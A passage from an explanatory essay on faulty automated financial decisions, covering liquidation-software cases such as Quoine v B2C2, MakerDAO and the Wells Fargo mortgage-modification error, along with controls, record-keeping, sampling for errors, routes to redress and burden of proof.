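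Getting the evidence took years. Nikolova reports in *Customer suing Interactive Brokers accuses company of withholding source code* that Batchelar complained in August 2020 that the broker had handed over apparently complete code for only three of six modules, although the court had ordered it to produce the code. The court refused the broker's request to stop his lawyers from questioning its chairman, according to FX News Group's *Interactive Brokers fails to secure protective order for Thomas Peterffy*. Relying on his agreement to pay the cost of collecting any negative balance, the broker had also counterclaimed for about $75,000, which is less than the software overpaid if his figures are right.

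The parties settled for $5 million, and the defendants denied wrongdoing. The court gave preliminary approval on 27 January 2026 and scheduled a final hearing for 17 June. ClaimDepot's *Interactive Brokers $5M Securities Class Action Settlement* lists up to $1.65 million for lawyers' fees, up to $1.7 million for their expenses and $100,000 for the representative plaintiff. If the court awarded these amounts in full, customers would share $1.55 million, less administration costs. Lotshaw (2026) reports in *Firms Seek $1.65M Fee In Interactive Brokers Settlement* that the lawyers valued the deal at $6.8 million, presumably because the broker will also cancel some customers' debts.

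The settlement did not establish whether the software was negligent, but its definition of an eligible customer is useful. A customer is eligible if the software made at least one trade for them that improved their margin position by less than three times the trade's cost. A trade that cost $1,000 and improved the position by $2,500 would count. A broker could program its software to stop before making a trade that falls below a similar ratio.

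### Quoine and the programmer's knowledge

If software sells a borrower's collateral at an absurd price, the borrower might hope to cancel the trade. The leading judgment on whether they can is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and lent money to some of its customers. In April 2017, after a change of passwords, its staff failed to update a program that used prices from other exchanges to place orders on Quoine's own market. As a result, few orders remained on that market. Quoine's software then classified two borrowers as short of collateral and bought Ether for them at whatever price was on offer.

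The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose program used a fallback price when it lacked market data. B2C2 received about ten bitcoin for each unit of Ether, roughly 250 times the normal rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Four judges, a majority of the court, held Quoine liable for breaking its contract, as Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports.

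Quoine argued that the borrowers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 should have known it. Because no one at B2C2 had decided to make the trades, the court examined what its programmer knew. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the trades would be open to challenge if the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer, and had acted to take advantage. The test covers what he knew from the time he wrote the program until the trade took place, so an owner who learns of an error and leaves the program running to exploit it may lose the profit. The majority found no such knowledge at B2C2.

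The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. According to *Algorithmic Contracts*, an article in the *Singapore Law Review*, he would have asked whether the mistake would be obvious to a reasonable person. That test would help borrowers more, since anyone looking at a price 250 times too high would suspect a fault. It would also leave buyers less sure of keeping what a program had bought cheaply.

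The law firm Kingsley Napley notes that the borrowers believed the platform had safeguards against such prices. The majority treated this as a mistaken assumption about how the platform worked, not about the terms of the trades. Asia Law Network concludes that it was up to Quoine to set limits and block trades at such prices. A rule blocking any forced trade at more than, say, twice the last reliable price would have stopped all of these trades.

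### Collateral sold for nothing at MakerDAO

Borrowers on the MakerDAO protocol lock up tokens such as Ether as collateral and receive Dai, a token designed to stay worth $1. In March 2020, a borrower's Ether had to be worth at least 150% of her debt. If it fell below that, the protocol auctioned the Ether, kept enough Dai to cover the debt and a 13% penalty, and returned any leftover collateral. Someone who owed 10,000 Dai against Ether worth just under $15,000 could expect to get back about $3,700 in Ether.

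On 12 March 2020 the price of Ether fell by more than 40%. A rush to use the blockchain raised fees sharply, and most bidders' programs could not get their bids through. A few bidders bid zero in the collateral auctions and won about $8.3 million of Ether, because an auction could end ten minutes after the last bid and no rival bid arrived in time. Borrowers who had expected a 13% penalty lost all their remaining collateral, and the protocol was left with more than five million Dai that no collateral backed.

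Holders of MakerDAO's voting token, MKR, decide its settings. The protocol covered the shortfall by creating and selling new MKR, which diluted their holdings. They then voted for much longer auctions and, in September 2020, against compensating borrowers. It is hard to regard the compensation vote as an independent review, because the holders had been responsible for the auction settings and would probably have paid any award. One borrower sued the foundation that had developed the protocol, and a federal judge in California sent his claim to arbitration.

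### Wrong prices in 2025 and 2026

On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices collapsed. Exchanges liquidated about $19 billion of positions held with borrowed money within a day, according to the data company CoinGlass. Most of these traders had bet on assets whose prices really did fall, but some customers of Binance, the largest exchange, complained about how it valued their collateral. They had used USDe, a token meant to be worth $1, which fell to about 65 cents on Binance while trading much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance used its own market's price, so 100,000 USDe counted as about $65,000 of collateral.

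Binance reported paying about $283 million to customers liquidated because of USDe and two other tokens whose prices had broken down in the same way. It excluded losses from the general fall in prices. It later announced $400 million in vouchers and loans for affected traders and firms, without accepting liability. The payments show that an exchange can compensate customers for a liquidation even though it can't reverse the sale, but Binance itself decided who qualified.

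Aave, a large lending protocol, had chosen to value USDe at the same price as USDT, a bigger dollar token, so the price on Binance did not trigger liquidations on Aave. If USDe had failed, the same setting could have let borrowers keep loans backed by nearly worthless collateral, at the depositors' expense.

Two failures in 2026 began with settings inside the protocols. In February, Moonwell, a smaller protocol, introduced a new price setup for cbETH, a token that represents Ether deposited to help run the blockchain. The setup should have multiplied the amount of Ether each token represents by the dollar price of Ether, but it left out the dollar price. It valued cbETH at about $1.12 instead of roughly $2,200, so liquidators could repay about a dollar of debt and take a whole token. Moonwell was left with about $1.8 million of debt that nobody would repay. Correcting the price required a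 vote and a waiting period of several days.

Aave's pricing error in March was smaller. Aave caps the price it uses for a similar token, wstETH, to stop anyone from artificially inflating it. The cap was set wrong and valued the token almost 3% too low. A loan with a health factor of 1.02 falls below 1 if the price drops by 3%, so the error was enough to liquidate about $26 million of heavily leveraged positions in 34 accounts. Aave's risk adviser promised that borrowers would be reimbursed in full. Checking against any market price would have exposed Moonwell's error at once, but a check that tolerates differences of 5% would have missed Aave's. Aave's error also came from a safeguard, so people who add protections have to test those as well.

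### Who can answer for the sale

A broker is the easiest to hold to account because it has a licence, a contract with the customer and control over every setting. Batchelar could also name the executive in charge of the software. At a protocol, several groups each control some of the settings.

Developers write the code and can explain it, but they may have no power to change it after release. Holders of voting tokens often have that power. In 2023 a federal judge in California allowed a negligence claim over a theft from the bZx protocol to proceed on the theory that its token holders were partners in a business, which could make them personally liable. The judge was ruling early in the case on what the victims had alleged and did not find anyone liable. Token holders may also be anonymous, and a person with 50 votes out of a million can do little to change a bad threshold.

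The price-feed supplier should answer for wrong data, though it usually has no contract with the borrower. At Moonwell the underlying prices were right, but the protocol combined them incorrectly. Under Dan Davies's rule that people are accountable only for what they can change, the person who prepared the new setup and the person who checked it are more accountable than voters who probably couldn't read the code. A proposal to change a setting should therefore name both people. It should also name someone who can suspend liquidations the same day, as Sunil Rao can suspend automatic refusals at Amira's bank.

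### Whether the borrower agreed to it

Lenders can argue that the borrower accepted the terms. Kofi knew that the platform could sell his tokens if the price fell below $50,000, and it did. He may have received a cheaper loan because the lender could rely on a quick sale. If he could have rejected the sale after seeing the morning's price, he would have kept the gain from any recovery and left the lender with the loss from any further fall.

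The defence is much weaker when the price is wrong. The borrower with ten units agreed to a sale below $2,500, but her collateral was trading at $3,000. Few borrowers can read the code that defines the price as whatever the feed reports, and even those who can don't know in advance that somebody will misconfigure the feed. Token holders may also have changed the settings since she took out the loan. These facts weaken the argument that she accepted the feed's price because she could have read the code.

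American courts have not settled how far a contract protects the firm. Batchelar had agreed to let his broker sell at any time and in any manner, yet his negligence claim survived. The Eleventh Circuit (2023), another federal appeals court, rejected claims against Robinhood, a broker that had restricted its customers' trading. The contract expressly allowed Robinhood to refuse trades, and the court held that it had no duty in negligence to avoid causing purely financial loss. The two decisions can be reconciled because Robinhood was using its right to refuse trades, while Batchelar's claim concerned allegedly defective liquidation software. But a borrower who relies on Batchelar's case outside Connecticut can expect the firm to cite the Robinhood decision.

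A contract also binds the firm. Quoine had a much better excuse than most for cancelling trades, since its own software had gone badly wrong, but it still had to honour them. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* describes the fault as a "catastrophic error in logic" in the platform. A lender that wants the right to cancel obviously faulty liquidations should write it into the terms in advance, with a definition of "faulty" and a time limit.

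### Controls and what they cost

Most of the useful controls are inexpensive on an ordinary day and costly in a crash.

| Control | What it can do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | At $2,750, tell the borrower with ten units that her health factor is 1.1; repaying $1,667 restores it to 1.2 | Very little, but no help if she is asleep or the price falls too fast |
| Partial sale | Sell only enough to make the loan safe again | More sales, at lower prices, if the fall continues |
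| Price check across sources | Ignore a report of $2,400 when two others show about $3,000 | A slower response when the lowest price is right; no protection if all the sources share one error |
| Limit on the sale price | Block bids of zero and purchases at 250 times the market rate | Some collateral stays unsold while it loses value |
| Pause | Give staff time to find a wrong price | Losses if the price is right; a risk that insiders use the pause to protect themselves |
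| Tests before release | Catch a $2,200 token valued at $1.12 | Staff time and later launches |
| Named owner | Ensure that someone can stop the sales and must explain them | Salary, cover at night, and more power in one person's hands |

A partial sale would have helped Kofi most. He owed $40,000 and his tokens were worth $49,000 when the program sold them all. If *x* is the amount it needed to sell and repay to restore his collateral to 125% of the debt, then

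(49,000 − *x*) / (40,000 − *x*) = 1.25,

which gives *x* = $4,000. He would have kept tokens worth $45,000 and owed $36,000. At the breakfast price, which valued his original tokens at $58,000, the remaining ones would have been worth about $53,265, leaving him $17,265 after the debt instead of $9,000. A platform might reasonably sell somewhat more than $4,000 to avoid selling again minutes later, but it would need a good reason to sell everything.

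Tests should cover market crashes as well as ordinary days. A broker or protocol can run its current settings against prices from 12 March 2020 and 10 October 2025, then repeat the test with most bidders absent and one price source frozen. It can also run a new price feed alongside the old one for a week before any loan depends on it. The owner of the settings should sign the results and record which failures the settings still allow.

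### The lenders' reply

Lenders object that every delay protects one borrower by putting other people's money at risk. Suppose the price in the ten-unit example really is falling, and a pause delays the sale until the price reaches $1,900. The collateral is then worth $19,000. Because liquidators take $1.05 of collateral for each dollar they repay, they can repay only $18,095 of the $20,000 debt. The protocol's reserve fund, if it has one, or its depositors must absorb the remaining $1,905. MakerDAO's token holders paid for its shortfall in 2020. On 10 October 2025, some exchanges closed traders' profitable positions because the traders on the losing side could no longer pay.

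The objection is a good one when the price is right, but it doesn't justify selling a sound loan on a false price. A firm often can't tell at first which situation it faces, so it has to compare the two mistakes. If *q* is the chance that the reported price is wrong, selling at once costs the borrower $3,125 in that case, while waiting costs the depositors $1,905 if the price is right and continues down to $1,900. Waiting does less expected harm when

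3,125*q* > 1,905(1 − *q*),

or when *q* is above about 38%. This treats a dollar lost by a borrower as equal to a dollar lost by a depositor, which the firm may dispute, and a smaller fall during the pause would make waiting cheaper.

When several independent sources agree, the chance of a wrong price is probably far below 38%, and the sale should go ahead. When one source differs from the others by 20%, as in the example, the chance may well be above 38%. A firm can estimate this chance by counting how often such disagreements involved a wrong price. The firm could then program a ten-minute pause for large disagreements only, after which sales would resume automatically unless the named owner extends the pause and records why.

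## Finding errors and compensating the people affected

People usually notice a wrong price on a lending protocol within hours, because borrowers lose collateral even though the market price hasn't moved. But a fault in the software that decides who gets help with a mortgage can last for years, because each wrong refusal looks like an ordinary one. Wells Fargo's software had such a fault from about 2010 to 2018, which court orders and regulators' findings describe in unusual detail.

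### The Wells Fargo mortgage error

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Treasury paid mortgage companies $1,000 for each struggling borrower whose loan they permanently modified, for example by lowering the payments. Wells Fargo used software to work out who qualified, based partly on the lawyers' fees for foreclosing on the home. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Supplemental Class Action Settlement* (2022), borrowers alleged that the bank added the maximum fee the programme allowed to the fees it had actually incurred, instead of capping the fees at that maximum. If the maximum was $2,000 and the lawyers had charged $1,500, the software would have used $3,500. The inflated fees made some borrowers who qualified appear ineligible.

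One of them was Alicia Hernandez, who owned a condominium in New Jersey and defaulted in 2012 or 2013. The bank refused her a trial modification and foreclosed in 2015. In 2018 it wrote to say that it had miscalculated, and enclosed a cheque for about $15,000.

The CFPB found in its 2022 order that the bank became aware of the problem with the calculation in late 2013, reviewed it, and concluded that the problem had not stopped anyone from getting a modification. The bank tried to correct the calculation but discovered in March 2018 that the correction had not worked.

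The number of known victims then kept growing. The first two rows of the table come from company filings, as reported by Fortune (2018) and WFAE (2018), a public radio station. The next two come from court orders, including the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Final Approval of Class Settlement*. The last comes from the CFPB. The amounts may overlap, so they can't be added together.

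| Date | Wrong outcomes | Homes lost | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | 625 customers | About 400 | $8 million set aside |
| November 2018 | 870 customers | About 545 | Not updated |
| October 2020 | No new count | 510 borrowers in the first settlement | $18.5 million, on top of $15 million already paid |
| January 2022 | No new count | 741 more borrowers | $21.9 million |
| December 2022 | About 3,200 accounts | Included, but not counted separately | About $77.2 million |

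Shortly after the judge approved the first settlement, the bank identified 741 borrowers who had lost their homes because of the same error. It had failed to find them during two years of litigation about that error.

Under the first settlement, borrowers who had received less than 38% of their unpaid balance got the difference, minus a deduction for time in arrears, with a minimum payment of $14,000. Someone who had owed $150,000 and already received $15,000 would get another $42,000 before any deduction. The borrowers' expert estimated their total losses at $65 million. After $4.9 million in legal fees and expenses, the borrowers had received at most $28.6 million from the bank, or 44% of that estimate.

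In September 2021 the OCC found that weak controls had kept Wells Fargo from detecting and counting wrong decisions in time, and that its internal auditors had not fully covered problems the bank already knew about. Wells Fargo neither admitted nor denied these findings. It also received a $250 million penalty, according to Mortgage Professional America's *Wells Fargo clears another regulatory hurdle, cuts down consent orders to three*. The OCC ended its order in March 2025, Wells Fargo (2025) announced.

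### Which check would have caught it

If the borrowers' account of the formula is right, a simple check that rejected any fee above the programme's maximum would have caught the error on the first day. Sunil Rao's software at Amira's bank could reject an impossible income in the same way.

The next chance came in late 2013, when Hernandez still had her home. Staff could have recalculated every past refusal with the correct fee. If even one had become an approval, that would have disproved the conclusion that nobody was affected.

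The bank had another chance to catch the problem when it tried to correct the first error. It said it made that correction in October 2015, but its wider review in 2018 found a related error. After changing a formula, a bank should run old files through the new version and compare the results with a calculation done by hand. The OCC's 2021 order requires this kind of testing after every change to the tools, as well as independent tests of whether the decisions are accurate.

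The regulator, the OCC, also had a chance to catch the fee error. In May 2016 it fined the bank $70 million, partly over a different error in a loan-decision tool. The tool had miscalculated escrow (money a lender collects for property taxes and insurance) on 76,720 accounts, which led to about 184 wrong refusals. The OCC ended its earlier order against the bank the same day, while the fee error was still causing wrong refusals. An error in one of a decision tool's formulas is a good reason to check the others, but apparently neither the bank nor the OCC checked them thoroughly enough.

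### Keeping enough to replay a decision

A bank can recalculate an old refusal only if it has kept the file. The file that an investigator uses to trace a refusal already contains most of what the recalculation needs, such as the model version, the cutoff and the fixed rules. The bank should also keep the facts exactly as they arrived, the values the software derived from them, anything a reviewer changed, and the notice it sent. The derived values are easy to overlook, but nobody could have seen the fee in the Wells Fargo case if the bank had stored only the refusals.

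*Response to Consultation*, which the Spanish outsourcing association AEPROSER submitted to the Financial Stability Board (an international body of financial authorities), distinguishes explainability from the ability to trace an individual decision. A bank may understand how its model behaves in general and still be unable to show how it reached one customer's result and who was responsible.

Staff should check a disputed decision in two ways. First, they should rerun it on the version of the tool that made it. If this doesn't reproduce the original result, the record is incomplete. Then they should calculate the result independently from the original documents, because a faulty tool will repeat its own mistake.

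The legal minimum for keeping records can be too short for finding old errors and compensating the people affected. Regulation B requires American lenders to keep most consumer applications for 25 months, although an applicant has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that deleted files at 25 months could not have traced an error that lasted eight years. Keeping everything forever creates other problems, because old files can leak, and European and UK law forbids firms to keep personal data longer than necessary. A reasonable compromise is to keep the decision file until the last date on which the customer could bring a claim, and to restrict who can open it.

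Delay also makes people harder to find. Of the 510 notices sent to borrowers in the first settlement, 57 came back undeliverable. Four of the borrowers the administrator had trouble reaching had died.

### Why complaints miss errors

Customers can't complain about a mistake they don't know about. From July 2013 to September 2018, Wells Fargo wrongly recorded about 190 mortgage borrowers as dead and so did not consider them for certain loan modifications. These modifications required no application, so the borrowers had no refusal to question. According to the CFPB, Wells Fargo is paying them about $2.4 million.

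Even a customer who receives a refusal may not know that software made the decision, and can't compare her case with anyone else's. Some customers give up after one call. Suppose a fault affects 1,000 people. If 30% suspect a mistake, a third of those complain, and staff recognise the fault in a fifth of the complaints, the bank will identify 20 cases. A manager who sees 20 cases among thousands of complaints could easily treat each as a one-off.

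Complaints are still valuable because they can reveal faults that nobody had thought to test for. In the United States, outsiders now have fewer of them to read. On 14 August 2026 the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing customers' written accounts and the charts based on its complaint data, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Ends Publication of Consumer Complaint Narratives and Data Visualizations* (2026). The CFPB argues that the accounts are unverified and one-sided, mislead consumers and needlessly harm companies' reputations. It will keep collecting complaints and sharing them with other regulators, and has moved previously published accounts to its public reading room.

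Berry's *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives* reports that complaints have roughly doubled each year, from 1.6 million in 2023 to 6.6 million in 2025. A journalist or lawyer looking for a hidden fault doesn't need a representative sample, though the CFPB is right that complaints are a poor guide to how common a problem is. Thirty similar stories about one lender treating living borrowers as dead would be enough to start asking questions. NCLC's *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database* objects that the public has lost data it could use to hold companies accountable. For finding hidden faults, the objection seems correct, because only companies and government agencies will routinely see new complaint narratives.

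### How many past decisions to check

A bank that doesn't want to wait for complaints can check a random sample of past decisions. Suppose a fault affects 1% of them. The chance that a single file is unaffected is 0.99, so the chance that *n* files are all unaffected is 0.99 to the power *n*. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected file, the bank needs

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or 299 files. A convenient shortcut is to divide three by the share affected.

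At 20 minutes a file, the review takes about 100 hours. Amira's bank refuses roughly 14,600 people a year, so a fault that affects 1% of refusals harms about 146 people a year. To find such a fault, 100 hours seems a small amount of work.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises the fault whenever she sees it. If she notices only 30% of errors, as Priya Shah might in the tests with planted errors, the bank needs almost 1,000 files. If the fault changes 10% of results close to the cutoff, the bank can reduce the number to 99 by drawing the same reviewer's files only from that group.

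The number of files a reviewer needs to check also depends on which error they look for. In the escrow case, only 0.24% of the miscalculated accounts ended in a wrong refusal, so a reviewer looking for wrong refusals among those accounts would have needed about 1,250 files for the same 95% chance of finding one. Recalculating the escrow figure would have revealed a mistake in the first file.

If a reviewer finds no faults in a sample of 299 files, any fault the reviewer could recognise probably affects less than 1% of decisions. The software may still have rarer faults, or faults the reviewer couldn't recognise.

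### From one file to everyone affected

Suppose Shah has corrected Amira's address history from four months to four years and approved her loan. Many banks would then close the complaint, but UK complaint rules also require firms to look for the root causes of complaints. Under FCA guidance, firms should also consider customers who may have suffered the same harm without complaining.

Rao traces the mistake to applications from a comparison website. Since a software update 26 weeks ago, the bank has read the website's figure for years at an address as months. He suspends automatic refusals of these applications that day, before he knows how many people are affected. The OCC's order similarly requires Wells Fargo to consider suspending foreclosures for affected borrowers until it has compensated them.

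He then reruns all 9,100 applications that came through the website, including those from people who never complained. Of about 2,500 refusals, 130 should have been approvals and another 60 should have gone to an underwriter. He checks the approvals too, because some customers may have paid too much. Beth Okafor, the validator, repeats the search with her own code, since a mistake in the search would miss some of the people affected, as happened with the 741 Wells Fargo borrowers.

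Compensation should put people where the right decision would have put them. If Amira had already borrowed £9,000 elsewhere for four years at 14% interest instead of her bank's 9%, she would be paying £22 a month more, or about £1,055 in total. The bank can refund that or take over the loan at its own rate. The loss is harder to value for someone who didn't borrow elsewhere and turned down a job because she had no car. A fixed minimum payment, with the option to claim more, spares most people from documenting small losses.

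The letter should explain the mistake in plain words, and accepting the money should not require the customer to give up her right to sue. The CFPB's order barred Wells Fargo from setting such a condition. The payments also need checking. In a separate case involving borrowers in bankruptcy, a compliance report published by the U.S. Department of Justice found that Wells Fargo had used a formula that made some refunds too small, and the bank had to pay another $658,344.

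Finally, Rao has to repair the data feed, add a check that would have caught the error, and test both. If developers have used the wrong address histories to train a newer model, they need to correct those records and retrain the model.

### Comparing the routes to redress

A customer whose bank won't correct a decision has several places to go. The table compares the main ones.

| Route | What it offers | Main weakness | Results |
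|---|---|---|---|
| Internal appeal | The quickest way to change the decision | The firm judges itself | UK firms have recently upheld somewhat more than half of all complaints |
| Financial Ombudsman Service (UK) | A free, independent ruling that binds the firm if the customer accepts it | Normally decides one case at a time | Upholds roughly a third of complaints |
| Data protection complaint (UK) | A copy of her data, usually within a month; the regulator can order corrections | The regulator can't award compensation, so she may have to sue | No comparable figure for automated credit decisions |
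| Private lawsuit (US) | Access to the firm's documents; one case can cover a whole group | Slow and expensive | First Wells Fargo settlement: 37% of the losses still recoverable |
| Regulator | Can make the firm search for everyone affected | The customer can't force it to act | Wells Fargo: about $24,000 per account on average |

The first two results cover all kinds of financial complaint, so they provide little evidence about automated decisions. The ombudsman's figure is more encouraging than it looks, because firms have already rejected most of the cases it handles.

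British customers usually have to complain to the firm first and give it up to eight weeks to respond. They then have six months to go to the ombudsman. They must normally complain within six years of the event or, if later, within three years of when they should have realised they had cause to complain. The three-year limit is important when a fault was hidden. The ombudsman is unlikely to tell a lender how much risk to accept, but it can consider whether the lender relied on incorrect information. Customers who aren't sure what went wrong could ask for their data before complaining and use it as evidence.

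The Wells Fargo litigation shows how much borrowers depend on access to documents. The judge first dismissed their contract claim and reinstated it only after they obtained more evidence from the bank. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Class Certification* (2020), he noted that many of them could not have afforded to develop this evidence or hire the experts on their own. He let only the contract claim proceed as a class action, and only for borrowers who had lost their homes. This excluded borrowers who were wrongly refused mortgage modifications but kept their homes. A separate lawsuit over the refusals settled for $12 million, including $9 million for borrowers, according to HousingWire's *Wells Fargo pays $12M for wrongly denying mortgage modifications*.

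A regulator is probably the best route when a fault affects thousands of people, since it can order a search that no single customer could demand. An internal appeal followed by the ombudsman is much quicker for correcting one wrong fact in one file.

### Reporting failures and near misses

A regulator can order a search only if it knows about the fault. According to The Paypers, the FCA said in a speech on 19 October 2026 that firms must include significant AI failures and near misses in their incident reporting.

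Near misses are worth reporting because several firms may use the same supplier. If Leo Baines, who is responsible for the credit bureau's score at Amira's bank, tests a new version and finds that it would lead the bank to refuse 240 more people a month, he can protect the bank's own customers. Reporting the result to the FCA could also protect customers of every other lender that buys the score.

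Much depends on what counts as significant. A firm that measures significance by its own losses could ignore thousands of wrong refusals, which cost it little. A better threshold would depend on how many people were affected and how badly each was harmed. It should also cover errors that the firm believes were harmless. Wells Fargo concluded in 2013 that its error was harmless. If it had reported the error, a regulator could have asked to see the calculation behind that conclusion. But if the threshold is too low, the FCA will receive so many trivial reports that its staff miss the serious ones.

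Reporting rules also discourage banks from looking for errors, because a bank that never checks a sample of its past decisions has nothing to report. The FCA would therefore need to ask firms how they search for errors as well as what they have found.

### Who should have to prove the error

In most lawsuits the person making the claim has to prove it. That is hard for someone like Hernandez, who could not have seen the fee in the bank's software. The law already eases this burden in some situations. Under the GDPR, a firm must be able to show that it handles data lawfully, and once a customer has shown that a breach of the regulation harmed her, the firm is liable unless it proves that it was not responsible. American federal courts can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party intended to keep them from the other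 side.

Firms reasonably object to carrying the burden themselves because they would face many weak claims and often don't know what the customer would have done if the decision had gone the other way. IEEE Spectrum's *Wells Fargo Quietly Reveals “Calculation Error” That Affected Customers’ Mortgage Loans* (2018) reports the bank's view that there was no clear "cause and effect" between the error and the foreclosures. Some borrowers would probably have lost their homes even with a modified loan.

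It makes sense to divide the burden of proof according to who has the evidence. The customer should show that the firm made a decision about her and give some reason to doubt it, such as a wrong fact in the notice. The firm should then have to replay the decision and show that it was right. If it can't because it kept no record, the court or ombudsman should presume that the decision was wrong. Otherwise a firm could improve its position by keeping fewer records.

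Neither the borrower nor the bank can easily prove what would have happened if the decision had been right. Suppose 1,000 borrowers each lost a home with $50,000 of equity after a bank's mistaken refusal, and the right decision would have saved 600 of the homes. The harm is $30 million. If each borrower has to prove that the right decision would have saved her home, perhaps 200 will manage it, and the bank pays $10 million. If the bank has to prove which homes would have been lost anyway, and can do so for only 100, it pays $45 million. Paying every borrower $30,000 gets the total right, although 600 people receive too little and 400 too much. A fair rule could start from $30,000 and let either side present evidence for a different amount.

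The presumption against a firm without records should also have a time limit, because no firm can keep every file indefinitely. If the law required lenders to keep decision files for six years, the presumption could last six years too, or longer if the firm had discovered the fault and not told its customers.
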